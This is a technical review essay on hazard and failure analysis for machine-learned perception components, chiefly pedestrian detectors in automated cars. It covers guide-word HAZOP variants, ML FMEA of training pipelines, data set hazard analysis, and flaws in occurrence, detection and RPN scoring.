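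Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculated how much interruption could lead to each of the four severity classes in ISO 26262, which run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (up to fatal):

| Severity | Impact speed (m/s) | Total interruption (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 to 5.3 | 1.97 to 2.29 |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 | 2.29 to 2.76 |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 | 2.76 to 3.57 |
| S3 | 10.3 to 15 | 3.57 to 7.83 |

These durations are for a single interruption at the worst moment. Several shorter interruptions with the same total duration do less damage. For example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 metres a second, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds is enough to cause the same impact. A limit based on one interruption therefore also covers several shorter ones.

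The analysts then work backwards through the software, looking for each module's weakest precondition, the full set of input errors that would produce the dangerous output. The model divides the 15 seconds into 150 steps, and a crash requires at least 19 steps without braking. The controller stops braking whenever the tracker reports no vehicle ahead, so the tracker must lose the vehicle for at least 19 steps. The tracker can compensate for some of the detector's misses but never adds any, so the detector's misses can cause a collision in this scenario only if it misses the vehicle in at least 19 of the 150 frames.

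The reasoning stops at the detector because nobody can specify which images would make a neural network miss a vehicle. Engineers instead test how often the dangerous pattern occurs, which gives them a more specific target for the detector than a general requirement for high recall.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested the method on real driving software in a detailed simulator. After adjusting the model to that car, they predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe. They then inserted between 23 and 27 misses at the worst moment and ran each case 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 misses, but it crashed in 17 per cent of runs with 24 and in every run with 27. The prediction was cautious mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible during the interruption. Based on these results, they propose limiting the probability of 24 or more misses in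 56 consecutive frames. That limit has less margin than the model's figure of 16, and even with no collisions in 100 runs, the true collision rate at 23 misses could still be around 3 per cent.

The backward reasoning also needs modules whose outputs people can interpret. The layers of an end-to-end network pass each other numbers with no agreed meaning, so analysts have nowhere to define a failure such as "vehicle missed". Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge this limit. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, likewise concludes that existing methods fail to capture how degraded perception spreads through such networks.

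### Guide words for perception

Deriving patterns takes a mathematical model of each scenario. Guide words require much less preparation. They come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed for flows through pipes. A team combines a word such as "less" with a property such as "pressure" and considers what would happen. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapted the words to the information that a perception system supplies to the software that makes decisions:

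| Guide word | Meaning for perception |
|---|---|
| No or not | Misses a relevant object |
| Less | Misses several objects |
| Part of | Fails to identify something that is there |
| More | Reports several objects too many |
| As well as | Reports something that is not there |
| Other than / instead | Gives the wrong class |
| Reverse | Gets a direction wrong, such as towards instead of away |
| Early | Identifies an object sooner than necessary, perhaps causing a needless response |
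| Late | Identifies an object too late for safe behaviour |
| Intermittent | Finds an object in some images but not others, or keeps changing its class |

Molloy and McDermid add "intermittent" to the standard HAZOP guide words. The Uber crash in Tempe shows why it is useful. They label the system's recognition of the danger 1.2 seconds before impact "late" and its repeated changes of classification "intermittent". Uber's software discarded the record of an object's movement every time the classification changed, so at one point it predicted that the woman crossing the road would move along the left-turn lanes. If the software had kept the record, the same changes might have done much less harm.

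A deviation can also be harmless. Molloy and McDermid show a Tesla display on which a cloud formation appears as a crossing truck, and they consider this unlikely to be hazardous because the image disappears as the car moves on. Another Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, an error that could lead to a rear-end collision if the car slowed down in response.

The team applies the guide words to one scenario at a time. For automatic lane centring, one property is the drivable area, and "as well as" means that the system recognises another area in addition to the road. On a motorway the car may move onto the hard shoulder, and in a town it may enter a cycle lane or drive on the pavement. The worksheet also has columns for causes and the resulting safety requirements.

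The causes are the weak part of this example. "Incorrect interpretation of Camera data" appears in row after row, alongside a faulty camera and bad weather. That entry covers a bad label, a hooded coat and a reliance on painted stripes, without helping engineers tell them apart. The guide words also overlap. Molloy and McDermid use the same picture of missed pedestrians to illustrate both "no" and "part of", and suggest that, with experience, some of the words may reduce to false positives and false negatives. But "late" and "intermittent" describe timing, which those two categories do not.

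### Guide words inside the model

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) looks for causes in the development and structure of the network. Its method, HILLS, applies guide words at three levels: the whole system, the life cycle of the learned component, and the layers inside it. HILLS adds the words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (for data that people cannot label).

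Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and YOLO, a widely used object detector, to find its dock. One row from each level shows how the analysis changes:

| Level | Deviation | Consequence | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | No action | Erratic path | No data from the camera | Acoustic guidance as a second source |
| Life cycle | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | People make mistakes in labelling | Check labels against the true objects |
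| Inside the model | Wrong feature extraction | Loss of information from the image | Unsuitable settings in a pooling layer, which condenses the image | Choose another type of pooling |

Qi and colleagues call the consequences at the two lower levels latent hazards, because a bad label cannot damage the vehicle until the system acts on the resulting error. A team can skip the innermost level if remedies at the higher levels are enough.

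The life-cycle level identifies causes that a list of wrong outputs leaves out, but "low prediction accuracy" is a vague consequence. HILLS would prompt a team to consider wrong labels, such as those that left out people in front of dark hedges. But the team would not find low accuracy when it tested for it, because the test set had the same gaps. The team would need to name the people affected in the worksheet and trace their absence from the labels to UCA-1.

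Connecting the levels is also difficult. Qi and colleagues propose using shared guide words as clues, so that "no localisation" at one level might be linked to "no action" at another. They acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective and that the approach works only when experts choose the same ones. They also sketch a probabilistic network linking causes, threats and remedies, but its numbers are illustrative.

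### Extending the FMEA handbook

The 2019 AIAG handbook lists seven ways a function can fail: no, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed function. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) examines how well these categories suit learned components and finds that this depends on the kind of output. A continuous output, such as a distance, can be too large or too small, but a categorical output is a choice from a fixed set, so it can be wrong without being too much or too little.

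Campean and colleagues tested the idea on a proposed cruise control that reads speed-limit signs. "Exceeding function" describes an overestimated distance to the sign, which is a continuous value. Neither "exceeding function" nor "degraded function" applies to the speed limit, because it is categorical. An incorrect speed limit counts as "partial function" instead. They also add "early function", partly so that different teams classify the same early output the same way.

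This helps teams use the terms consistently, but it can hide differences in danger. The car may speed through a town if the system reads 30 as 120, or brake hard on a motorway if it reads 120 as 30. Both errors are "partial function", so engineers still have to separate them when they consider effects, as they would in a worksheet with a row for each confusion. Campean and colleagues examined a concept, so their case shows that the categories can describe such a system, but not that they reveal failures in a working one.

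Other researchers have extended standard lists in a similar way. The DeepSTPA method adds categories of unsafe control action, and other work compiles failure lists for language models.

### Finding the inputs that cause errors

A detector's output can be wrong in a limited number of ways. It can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or give the wrong class, position, movement or timing. A team can work through these possibilities for each scenario, but not through all the inputs that cause them. For example, none of the guide words would lead a team directly to the reflective strips that caused failures in two of the cars in Kidd and Spivey's trials.

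Some methods also apply guide words to the inputs. Salay and colleagues recommend CV-HAZOP, in which analysts model the computer vision process and use guide words to find ways of disturbing it. A team then selects the disturbances that matter for its task and driving conditions. This produces a much better starting list than guesswork, but the list can only contain conditions that people can describe.

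Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that identifying triggering conditions, as ISO 21448 requires, may be neither possible nor necessary. A network may miss an object because of the object's surroundings, or because of image noise that nobody can describe. Proving the cause would require two images that differ only in the suspected condition, and these may be impossible to make. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose dividing the driving conditions into groups, for example by weather, road layout and type of vehicle, and measuring how often the dangerous error pattern occurs in each. Engineers could then limit the risk without explaining individual errors.

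That is a sound way to handle unexplained errors if the test data resemble actual driving. But a group's average can hide a danger, just as overall recall can. If engineers test "adults at night" as one group and few of the adults wear reflective strips, the detector can pass even if it misses nearly everyone wearing them. Engineers must suspect that the strips cause misses before they can test for this separately. For this reason, Czarnecki and Kuwajima still give lists of known triggering conditions a role in choosing the groups and the test data.

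Salay and colleagues reserve part of the permitted risk for crashes that none of their patterns cover. They suggest basing its size on a US catalogue of situations that precede crashes, which accounts for 99.4 per cent of reported crashes involving light vehicles, and using the remaining 0.6 per cent as a starting point. They acknowledge that this assumes data on crashes caused by people also apply to automated cars. Those data are little help in estimating how often an automated car will make errors that people very rarely make, such as braking for the moon.

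## FMEA of the training pipeline

Engineers can learn from testing that a detector misses too many people in the dark. To correct this, they have to change how they made it, for example by collecting different pictures or redrawing the labels. Process FMEA suits that task because it is a method for examining the steps in making a product.

### Training as a production process

A defect introduced while training a detector may cause no harm until much later. Similarly, a brake pad fitted backwards in a bicycle factory causes no trouble until a rider brakes hard. If labellers overlook people in front of dark hedges, no accident happens that day, but months later a car using the detector fails to brake for someone standing there.

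Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, build a method on this parallel. Most of them work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles, and one works for TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. They treat the training pipeline as the process and the trained model as its output. According to the transcript of Torc's public session *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (June 2025), the method rests on the idea that a good process should produce a good model.

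An FMEA of how people use a model gives much less detail about training. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) analyses one such clinical process and lists only three causes of a wrong prediction: a hardware failure, an unstable model and an improper input. A hospital can use such a worksheet to decide where staff should check the model's output, but a developer can't tell from "unstable model" whether to change the pictures, the labels or the training program.

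The comparison with a factory is imperfect. An inspector can check a brake pad against a drawing of the correct part, but nothing similar specifies the correct weights for a network, so a detector can be unsafe even if every step in making it went to plan. Mistakes in training also do wider damage, because a poor request for training data affects every car that carries the resulting detector, while a bad shift at the factory spoils only one day's bicycles.

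### The eleven steps

Schmitt and colleagues divide the pipeline into eleven steps and list between three and six failures for each, with remedies. This table gives one failure from each step:

| Step | Failure | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The team gives priority to the wrong requests, which biases the model | Consult experts on the conditions of use |
| 2. Collect data | Data collected by hand do not match the request | Automate collection and monitor it |
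| 3. Ingest data (bring them together in one store) | Delays leave the model with outdated data | Check the data for accuracy and completeness |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt data lead to wrong predictions | Check the format of the data automatically |
| 5. Preprocess data | Wrong scaling distorts relationships in the data | Automate the choice of input features |
| 6. Train model | The model fits its training examples too closely | Compare results across different subsets of the data |
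| 7. Tune model | Irrelevant features reduce accuracy | Remove them |
| 8. Analyse model | A single metric gives an incomplete picture | Use several metrics |
| 9. Deploy model | Poor monitoring hides a decline in performance | Log predictions and set alerts |
| 10. Validate model | An unrepresentative test set gives false confidence | Test with real-world data |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Nobody notices that performance is drifting | Monitor for drift and set safety indicators |

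Validation comes after deployment because deployment, in step 9, means moving the model from the cloud to the vehicle's own processor. That processor has less memory and computing power. Engineers may have to reshape the model to fit, so they test it again before it goes into the field.

One remedy in step 9 restricts what the product can do. Schmitt and colleagues advise against online learning, in which a model keeps training while in use, because its behaviour could then change without anyone testing the new version.

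### The pre-filled template

The team records its analysis in a worksheet. Most of the columns come from an ordinary process FMEA, and another is for guide words.

Schmitt and colleagues changed four columns of the FMEA template and filled them in beforehand: the pipeline step, the model's failure mode, the possible causes in the pipeline, and the current best practice or process control. A development team therefore starts with a long list of possible problems, which it can edit and rate. The template is open source, and they expect companies to adapt it because pipelines differ.

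One published row concerns preprocessing, in which engineers clean the raw data and convert them into a form suitable for training:

| Field | Published entry, slightly shortened |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Missing |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values can introduce biases |
| Best practice | Standardise data cleaning procedures |

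Suppose the car's camera sometimes fails to record its exposure setting in very low light, and a cleaning program deletes every picture with a missing value. Most of the deleted pictures show streets at night, so the detector trains on very few night pictures, even though no one decided to exclude them. A standard rule could keep these pictures and mark the exposure as unknown.

The next two preprocessing rows list wrong scaling as the cause for the guide word "incorrect", and inadequate feature engineering, meaning poor preparation of the model's inputs, as the cause for "too little". Both rows have the same failure mode as the first, "insufficient data preprocessing", which describes wrong scaling poorly because the engineers did scale the data, but incorrectly.

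The entries also mix causes, such as "poor handling of missing values", with effects, such as "can introduce biases". The paper's summary of the columns adds to the confusion by matching the "causes" column to the effects column of an ordinary process FMEA, although Schmitt and colleagues treat it as a list of causes in their slides. A team using the template would do better to split each entry, because changing the cleaning rule removes the cause, while testing for bias only reveals the effect.

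### A row for pedestrians at night

The template becomes more useful when a team replaces its general entries with details of its own system. Suppose the braking car's developers ask for 100,000 street pictures with pedestrians in them and do not specify the time of day. The camera crews work office hours. As a result, only 2 per cent of the pedestrians in the collection are out after dark, although the car's drivers meet half their pedestrians then. The entries and ratings below are invented:

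| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Collect data requests |
| Function | Specify pictures that cover the conditions in which the car will operate |
| Guide word | Too little |
| Failure mode | The request produces too few pictures of pedestrians after dark |
| Cause | The request sets a total but no minimum for night, and crews work by day |
| Effect on the detector | Recall is 70 per cent after dark, although it is 99 per cent overall |
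| Effect on the car | The controller does not brake for a pedestrian at night (UCA-1), and the car hits the person (H-1, L-1) |
| Current control | Test on pictures held back from the same collection |
| Severity | 10 |
| Occurrence | 6 |
| Detection | 8 |
| RPN | 10 × 6 × 8 = 480 |
| Action | Set a minimum number of night-time pedestrians for training; collect a separate night test set; switch off automatic braking after dark until recall there meets its target |

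Detection scores a poor 8 because the current control has the same flaw as the training data. The test pictures come from the same crews, so they also contain few people after dark. In step 10, Schmitt and colleagues list a test set that depends on the training data as a failure and recommend collecting an independent one.

The same accident could appear under several steps. If the request had included a minimum for night pictures and the crews had ignored it, the row would belong under "collect data", and the remedy would be to count the night pictures as they arrived. The reliance on a single metric, which let an overall recall of 99 per cent pass, belongs under step 8. The team has another chance to stop the defect at each of these steps, as long as the later checks do not use the same daytime pictures.

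Experiments support the link between night and missed pedestrians. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found average miss rates of about 17 per cent by day for both men and women. At night the rates rose to 33 per cent for men and 37 per cent for women, and the difference between the sexes was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors. A team that sets a minimum for night images should therefore also check recall for men and women separately.

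These results don't show whether the detectors needed more night pictures or whether people are harder to see in the dark. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) gives evidence that training data matter a great deal. It uses the log-average miss rate, the share of pedestrians missed averaged over a range of false-alarm levels. After further training on real night pictures, one detector scored 14 per cent at night and 15 per cent by day. The two test sets contain different scenes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the night-time gap is avoidable.

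The same study tested a remedy that needs few or no labelled night pictures. An image generator turns labelled daytime pictures into night scenes, and the labels stay valid. With the best generator and a small number of real night pictures, equal to 5 per cent of the synthetic set, the YOLO detector reached a miss rate of 17 per cent, compared with 16 per cent when trained on the full set of real night pictures. Without any real night pictures, only one of the generators compared improved on daytime-only training. An action such as "add synthetic night images" is therefore too vague for a worksheet, because the choice of generator can determine whether it works.

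### Hazard analysis of the data set

The severity of 10 in the night row comes from outside the pipeline. The developers know from their earlier analysis of the car that a pedestrian the car fails to detect can die, which they could not learn from a request for pictures alone.

An earlier proposal, *Proposing the Use of Hazard Analysis for Machine Learning Data Sets* (Carter, Chan and colleagues, 2023), starts from that knowledge. Engineers at a US Army aviation and missile centre and a contractor wrote it for the Journal of System Safety. They observe that most data set checks compare the number of examples of each attribute with the number expected, without considering how much each attribute matters for safety. A data set with exactly the planned 2 per cent of night-time pedestrians could pass such a check even if that were too few for safety.

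Carter and colleagues propose a "data FMEA", which examines how a missing or wrong attribute in the data would affect the learned model. The team starts with the hazard assessment of the whole system, the data requirements and the plan for obtaining the data. It does the analysis before choosing sources or collecting data, so that it can give priority to the attributes that matter most for safety. For the braking car, the team would see that missing a pedestrian at night can be fatal and ask for pictures of pedestrians at night first. It might accept a shortage of pictures of parked bicycles.

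Once the data have been collected, the team compares them with the analysis. It can fill gaps with synthetic data or add a requirement elsewhere in the system, and it reports any remaining gaps to the certification authority. The same reasoning can apply to reinforcement learning, except that analysts examine the training scenarios instead of the attributes of a data set.

Carter and colleagues take their example from CV-HAZOP, the guide-word analysis of computer vision that Salay and colleagues also recommend. Each of CV-HAZOP's 1,469 entries links a disturbance in part of the vision process to a consequence and a risk. Carter and colleagues leave two further items for later, the expected effect on the learned model and, where data permit, its probability. These are the hardest to fill in. An engineer can easily see that a lack of night pictures is bad, but predicting that it will reduce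 recall to 70 per cent usually requires training and testing a detector.

Guide words can also help a team examine the data set directly. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" for writing data set requirements, and gives missing night-time pedestrians as an example. It notes that the work is labour-intensive and relies on expert judgement.

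### Step zero and ground truth

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds two stages to the pipeline. "Step zero" covers problem definition and a hazard analysis of the whole system. A new step 5 covers the construction of reward signals or ground truth, the answers that training treats as correct.

Step zero makes a hazard and risk analysis part of the method. The 2025 version already had a column for the effect on the larger system, but none of its eleven steps produced the information for it, which had to come from other analyses. At the 2025 session, Torc's speakers explained that severity ratings come from the FMEA of the whole system. One of them said that, as a safety assessor, he would object to a team that used the method without a hazard and risk analysis.

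In the night row, a team that skipped step zero could write "biased model" as the effect and give it a severity of 5. A team with the hazards listed can trace the defect from the missing pictures to low recall after dark, then to the missing Brake command and a death. It can also see that two defects of the same size deserve different ratings, because a shortage of night-time pedestrians can lead to H-1, while a shortage of litter bins may lead only to some needless braking.

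The new step 5 covers labelling, which was not one of the original eleven steps. The 2025 paper mentions cleaning bad labels only as an example under preprocessing. A team following the paper's steps could check how the pictures are collected, formatted and scaled without considering how labellers decide what counts as a pedestrian.

One speaker at the 2025 session pointed out that a learned component may fail because the right training data has systematic labelling errors, though engineers who trace a failure to such a component often conclude that they need more data. Labelling errors caused the failure with the people in front of dark hedges. If the same labellers worked on another 100,000 pictures under the same instructions, they would repeat the mistake. Under step 5, a team could use the guide word "missing" to trace the errors to labellers skipping figures they can barely see. It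 could then have a second group label a sample of twilight pictures and compare the results.

Reward signals need the same attention because they serve as labels in reinforcement learning. For example, suppose engineers train a humanoid robot to carry boxes and reward it for each box that reaches the shelf. If the reward has no penalty for contact with people, training can favour a short route that brushes past a worker. Analysing the data steps would not reveal this problem, because no picture is missing and no label is wrong. A team could find it by asking what is "missing" from the reward and comparing the answer with the hazards from step zero.

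*The ML FMEA in Action* illustrates the two new stages with applications to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. It also introduces rating criteria designed for machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous in use.

### How much the method adds

Many of the remedies in the 2025 template, such as "use several metrics" and "schedule regular updates", are general good practice and would suit a spam filter as well as a braking system. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that specialists already know most of them, but argue that developers tend to apply them piecemeal, in response to poor performance, and that a systematic list makes it harder to miss a step. They also want developers and safety assessors to have a common vocabulary. These are reasonable benefits of a checklist, but the team still has to supply the hazard-specific part of the analysis.

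Some remedies do not match their failures. For instance, checking data for completeness does not prevent it from arriving late. For a wrong choice of algorithm, the paper recommends automated tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. Tuning improves the chosen algorithm but may leave the wrong one in place. A better remedy, given in the slides, is to train several types of model on the same data and compare them.

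Filling in the controls beforehand creates another risk, because the detection rating depends on what a company actually does. If the sheet already lists "monitor for drift" under current practice, a hurried team may leave the entry there and give itself a good rating for monitoring that nobody has set up. The team should treat each pre-filled control as a suggestion until someone produces evidence that it exists.

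The template also works better for some causes than others. It works well for the hooded coats from the northern town. Under data requests, Schmitt and colleagues warn that the seasons may change before a model is ready and recommend specifying the place, season, time of day and weather. A team that followed this advice would have a good chance of requesting data from northern streets in November.

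The detector that relied on painted stripes is a harder case because its pictures and labels had no faults. The template recommends diverse sampling and a thorough analysis of errors. Either could expose the problem if someone thought to include people crossing away from the stripes, but no entry directs a team to do so. At the 2025 session, one of the speakers was asked how the method would cover unknown dangers in perception, and replied that it was one tool among many and could help a group of experts think of some of them.

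In 2025, Schmitt and colleagues left a demonstration of the method's benefits to future work, and said at the session that Torc had spent several months applying it to a model. The abstract of *The ML FMEA in Action* calls the result "a proven, practice-driven methodology", but "proven" is too strong on the evidence given there, which includes neither the number of defects found nor a comparison with a team working without the template. The applications show that teams can use the method on real products, and the two new stages correct real omissions.

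Outsiders could judge the benefits better if a company published a completed worksheet along with the model's later test failures. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a precedent for such openness. It presents a complete safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. Both the system and the safety case are available under an open-source licence, though the choice of a very narrow operational design domain kept the argument manageable.

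## Scoring severity, occurrence and detection for a learned component

An occurrence rating of 3 for the worn brushes means about one motor in 15,000 fails. The maker can estimate this rate from an endurance test or from the failure record of an earlier model. The rate depends on how people use the car, since heat and hard braking wear the brushes faster, but engineers know the few conditions that matter and can test across their whole range.

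The detector has no comparable rate of its own. It gives the same output every time it receives the same picture, so how often it misses a pedestrian depends on which pictures the camera takes. Its overall miss rate is a sum over conditions:

total miss rate = sum of (share of pedestrians met in each condition × miss rate in that condition)

Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 10 per cent at night (invented figures):

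| Pedestrians met at night | Contribution of day | Contribution of night | Total miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 1% = 0.95% | 0.05 × 10% = 0.5% | 1.45% |
| 20% | 0.80 × 1% = 0.8% | 0.20 × 10% = 2% | 2.8% |

The total nearly doubles even though nobody has changed the model. Winter or a sale to a company whose staff drive home after midnight could cause such a change. The shares have to be based on pedestrians encountered rather than hours on the road, because a driver who is out late only on Saturdays may still meet many people leaving bars.

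Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, suggest giving a classifier a different failure probability for each set of circumstances, as one would for a hardware part at different temperatures. An FMEA team can do this by giving night its own row. The 10 per cent figure for night then stays valid when the share of night driving changes, although it still depends on the mix of clothing, weather and street lighting at night.

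Units cause a further difficulty. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which deals with aviation, warns that safety engineers and machine learning specialists both work with probabilities but often define the key concepts differently. Aviation targets are probabilities per flight hour, whereas detector tests measure misses per pedestrian or per picture. The braking car's camera takes 108,000 pictures an hour, most of which show no pedestrian. Converting a miss rate per picture into accidents per hour requires knowing how often the car meets pedestrians and how many misses in a row cause a crash.

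Of the three scores, severity changes least for a learned component, because it comes from the hazard analysis of the whole car. But the conditions that make errors more frequent can also make them more harmful. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that has to stop for an obstacle. At higher speeds, its sensors detect the obstacle later and it needs more room to stop. A team that multiplies an average occurrence by a typical severity will therefore underestimate the risk at high speed.

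### Two detectors in the dark

Suppose the makers add a second detector, and each misses 10 per cent of pedestrians at night. Both will miss the same person in 1 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.1) if their errors are independent, but in up to 10 per cent if their errors coincide.

Shared gaps in training data can push the joint miss rate towards the upper end of its range. Suppose one night-time pedestrian in ten wears dark clothing, and both training sets contain hardly anyone dressed that way. Each detector misses 82 per cent of people in dark clothing and 2 per cent of the others, or 10 per cent overall. Even if the errors are independent within each group, both detectors miss 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02², or about 6.8 per cent of all pedestrians at night. Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives only 1 per cent because it doesn't account for the effect of dark clothing on both detectors.

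These figures are invented, but there is evidence that different models share weaknesses. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* describes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. An example made for one model often makes other models fail too. Because these inputs are altered deliberately, they do not show how often two detectors would miss the same pedestrian by chance.

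Some conditions are also difficult for more than one type of sensor. Werling and colleagues observe that radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. Training each sensor's network on a separate data set, as they recommend, does not remove such errors. Reliability engineers have standard models for dependent failures, but good components fail together so rarely that there is little data for estimating the dependence.

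### What occurrence scales measure

Published occurrence scales differ by large factors. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) gives a conventional scale for product design. The medical paper takes its scale from a radiotherapy task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine.

| Scale | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
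| ReliaMag | 1: less than 1 in 1.5 million | 10: more than 1 in 2 |
| *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* | 1: at most 1 in 1 million | 9–10: at least 1 in 20 |
| *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* | 1: less than 1 in 10,000 | 10: more than 1 in 20 |

A detector that misses 10 per cent of pedestrians at night is in the top band of both the design scale and the medical scale. At the bottom of the medical scale, failure rates of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2 million get the same rating. That may be precise enough for a clinic that treats a few thousand patients a year, but it would not show a hundredfold improvement in a function that millions of cars use every day.

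The medical paper rates three causes of a wrong prediction in a clinic that uses a model to help find tumours in scans:

| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Unstable model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

The ranking is plausible, but the 3 for the unstable model is a judgement rather than a measurement. That judgement assumes that nobody attacks the model and that ordinary variation between scans will not affect it much. The paper warns against using these values as a reference for a real clinic.

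Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, proposes deriving the occurrence rating from validation data. A model that is 94 per cent accurate, for example, has a failure rate of about 6 per cent. This is easy and better than guessing, but accuracy combines errors with very different consequences. Suppose 100 of 1,000 validation scans show a tumour and the model gets 60 scans wrong. Its accuracy is 94 per cent whether those errors are all false alarms, meaning it found every tumour, or all missed tumours, meaning it missed 60 per cent of them.

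The figure also depends on the mix of patients in the validation set. In Ranjith's examples, one model's accuracy fell by 8 to 15 per cent when hospitals abroad or with older equipment used it. Another's fell from 94 to 87 per cent in six months without triggering an alert, which means its failure rate more than doubled, from 6 to 13 per cent. Ranjith tells teams to consider real-world performance and the frequency of each scenario as well, but does not say how to combine them with the validation result. The weighted sum would do that, provided the team has a separate error rate for each type of patient and scanner.

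Both medical proposals rate a finished model, whereas ML FMEA rates the steps that produce one. Any criteria for ML FMEA, including those that Schmitt and colleagues introduced in 2026, must define what occurrence measures. In the bicycle factory, it is the share of bicycles with a brake pad fitted backwards. But a training pipeline produces one model, and every car receives a copy. In the worksheet row about missing night pictures, an occurrence of 6 could therefore mean the chance that a data request sets no minimum for night pictures, or the share of pedestrians that the resulting detector misses. A company can measure the share of missed pedestrians in a test, but it can hardly measure the chance of a bad request if it writes only two a year, so that rating will remain a judgement about how carefully the team works.

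### Detection when a wrong output looks right

A pressure sensor shows when a pump builds no pressure, but a detector that misses a pedestrian reports an empty road, which is also the correct report for most of a journey. The controller cannot tell a missed pedestrian from an empty road by the output alone. Confidence scores help only partly, because a network can give a person in a black coat the same low score as a shadow. Ranjith calls such failures silent and expects detection ratings between 6 and 10 for them, which raises the RPN of every serious failure.

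"Detection" also has two meanings. In the row for the worn brushes, it means the chance that a test will reveal the problem before the car goes on sale. Ranjith instead bases it on monitoring during use, feedback from clinicians and fallback measures. A company might have an excellent set of night pictures for testing but no way to notice a missed pedestrian on the road, so one number cannot describe both. A team can avoid the confusion by recording the chance of catching a defective model before release separately from the chance of catching a wrong output in time.

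Conventional detection scales can mislead even for tests before release. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* bases the rating on the type of check. A failure with no apparent way to detect it gets 9 or 10, one covered by a pass/fail or reliability test gets 2 to 4, and one covered by a real-life product test gets 1. This is reasonable for brushes, which wear on any road, but it would also give the best possible rating to a detector that engineers had tested only on daytime roads.

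The detection scale is also easy to misapply because it runs in reverse, with higher scores for failures that are harder to detect. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), a study of safety engineering methods for responsible machine learning, tells teams to score the likelihood of detection from 1 for least likely to 10 for most likely, and then treats a higher RPN as a higher risk. A team that followed these instructions would raise the priority of the failures it was best at catching and lower the priority of those it was likely to miss.

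The medical paper's scale is more useful here because it rates the probability that a failure goes unnoticed, from 1 for less than 0.01 per cent to 10 for more than 20 per cent. Suppose the braking car's second detector monitors the first. In the dark-clothing example, the first detector misses 10 per cent of pedestrians and both detectors miss 6.8 per cent. About 68 per cent of the first detector's misses therefore go unnoticed, so the monitor should be rated 10. A team might wrongly assume that only 10 per cent go unnoticed, because the second detector misses 10 per cent of pedestrians at night.

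A person can be a better monitor if they look at the evidence independently. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* gives the unstable model a detection rating of 10 when it produces its output. At the next step, where physicians interpret the scan, a faulty output gets a 2. A wrong treatment requires both a wrong output and a physician who misses it. The rating of 2 is justified only if the physician studies the scan as well as the model's answer.

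The paper also recommends that clinics regularly run the model on their own test set, including corrupted and deliberately altered scans as well as ordinary ones, much as radiotherapy departments measure the dose from their machines. These tests can show that a software update has made the model worse, but not that the model has just missed a tumour in a particular patient.

### Multiplying ranks

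Even with sound ratings, very different failures can have the same RPN, which is partly why the car industry's 2019 handbook dropped it. Ratings of 10, 2 and 3 give 60, and so do 3, 4 and 5, although the first failure may kill someone and the second is a nuisance. According to an article in Quality Digest, the ratings are ranks. They put failures in order but do not measure the distance between them, so multiplying the ratings has no valid meaning.

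On ReliaMag's occurrence scale, the RPN rises much more slowly than the failure frequency. Raising the occurrence rating from 1 to 3 triples the RPN, but the failure is at least 100 times as frequent. Raising it from 3 to 10 multiplies the RPN by 3.3, but the failure is at least 7,500 times as frequent.

The usual reply is that the RPN is not a measure of risk, only a way to decide what to work on first. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) describes this use in quality improvement, where a team calculates an RPN for each of several problems and works on the one with the largest. Teams do need some order, and a row with an RPN of 480 will usually deserve attention before one with 18.

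But the order itself can depend on how the levels are numbered, which is arbitrary. If a team labels the same ten levels from 0 to 9 instead of from 1 to 10, the dangerous failure scores 9 × 1 × 2 = 18 and the nuisance scores 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, so the nuisance comes first. With labels from 2 to 11, the scores are 132 and 120, and the dangerous failure comes first.

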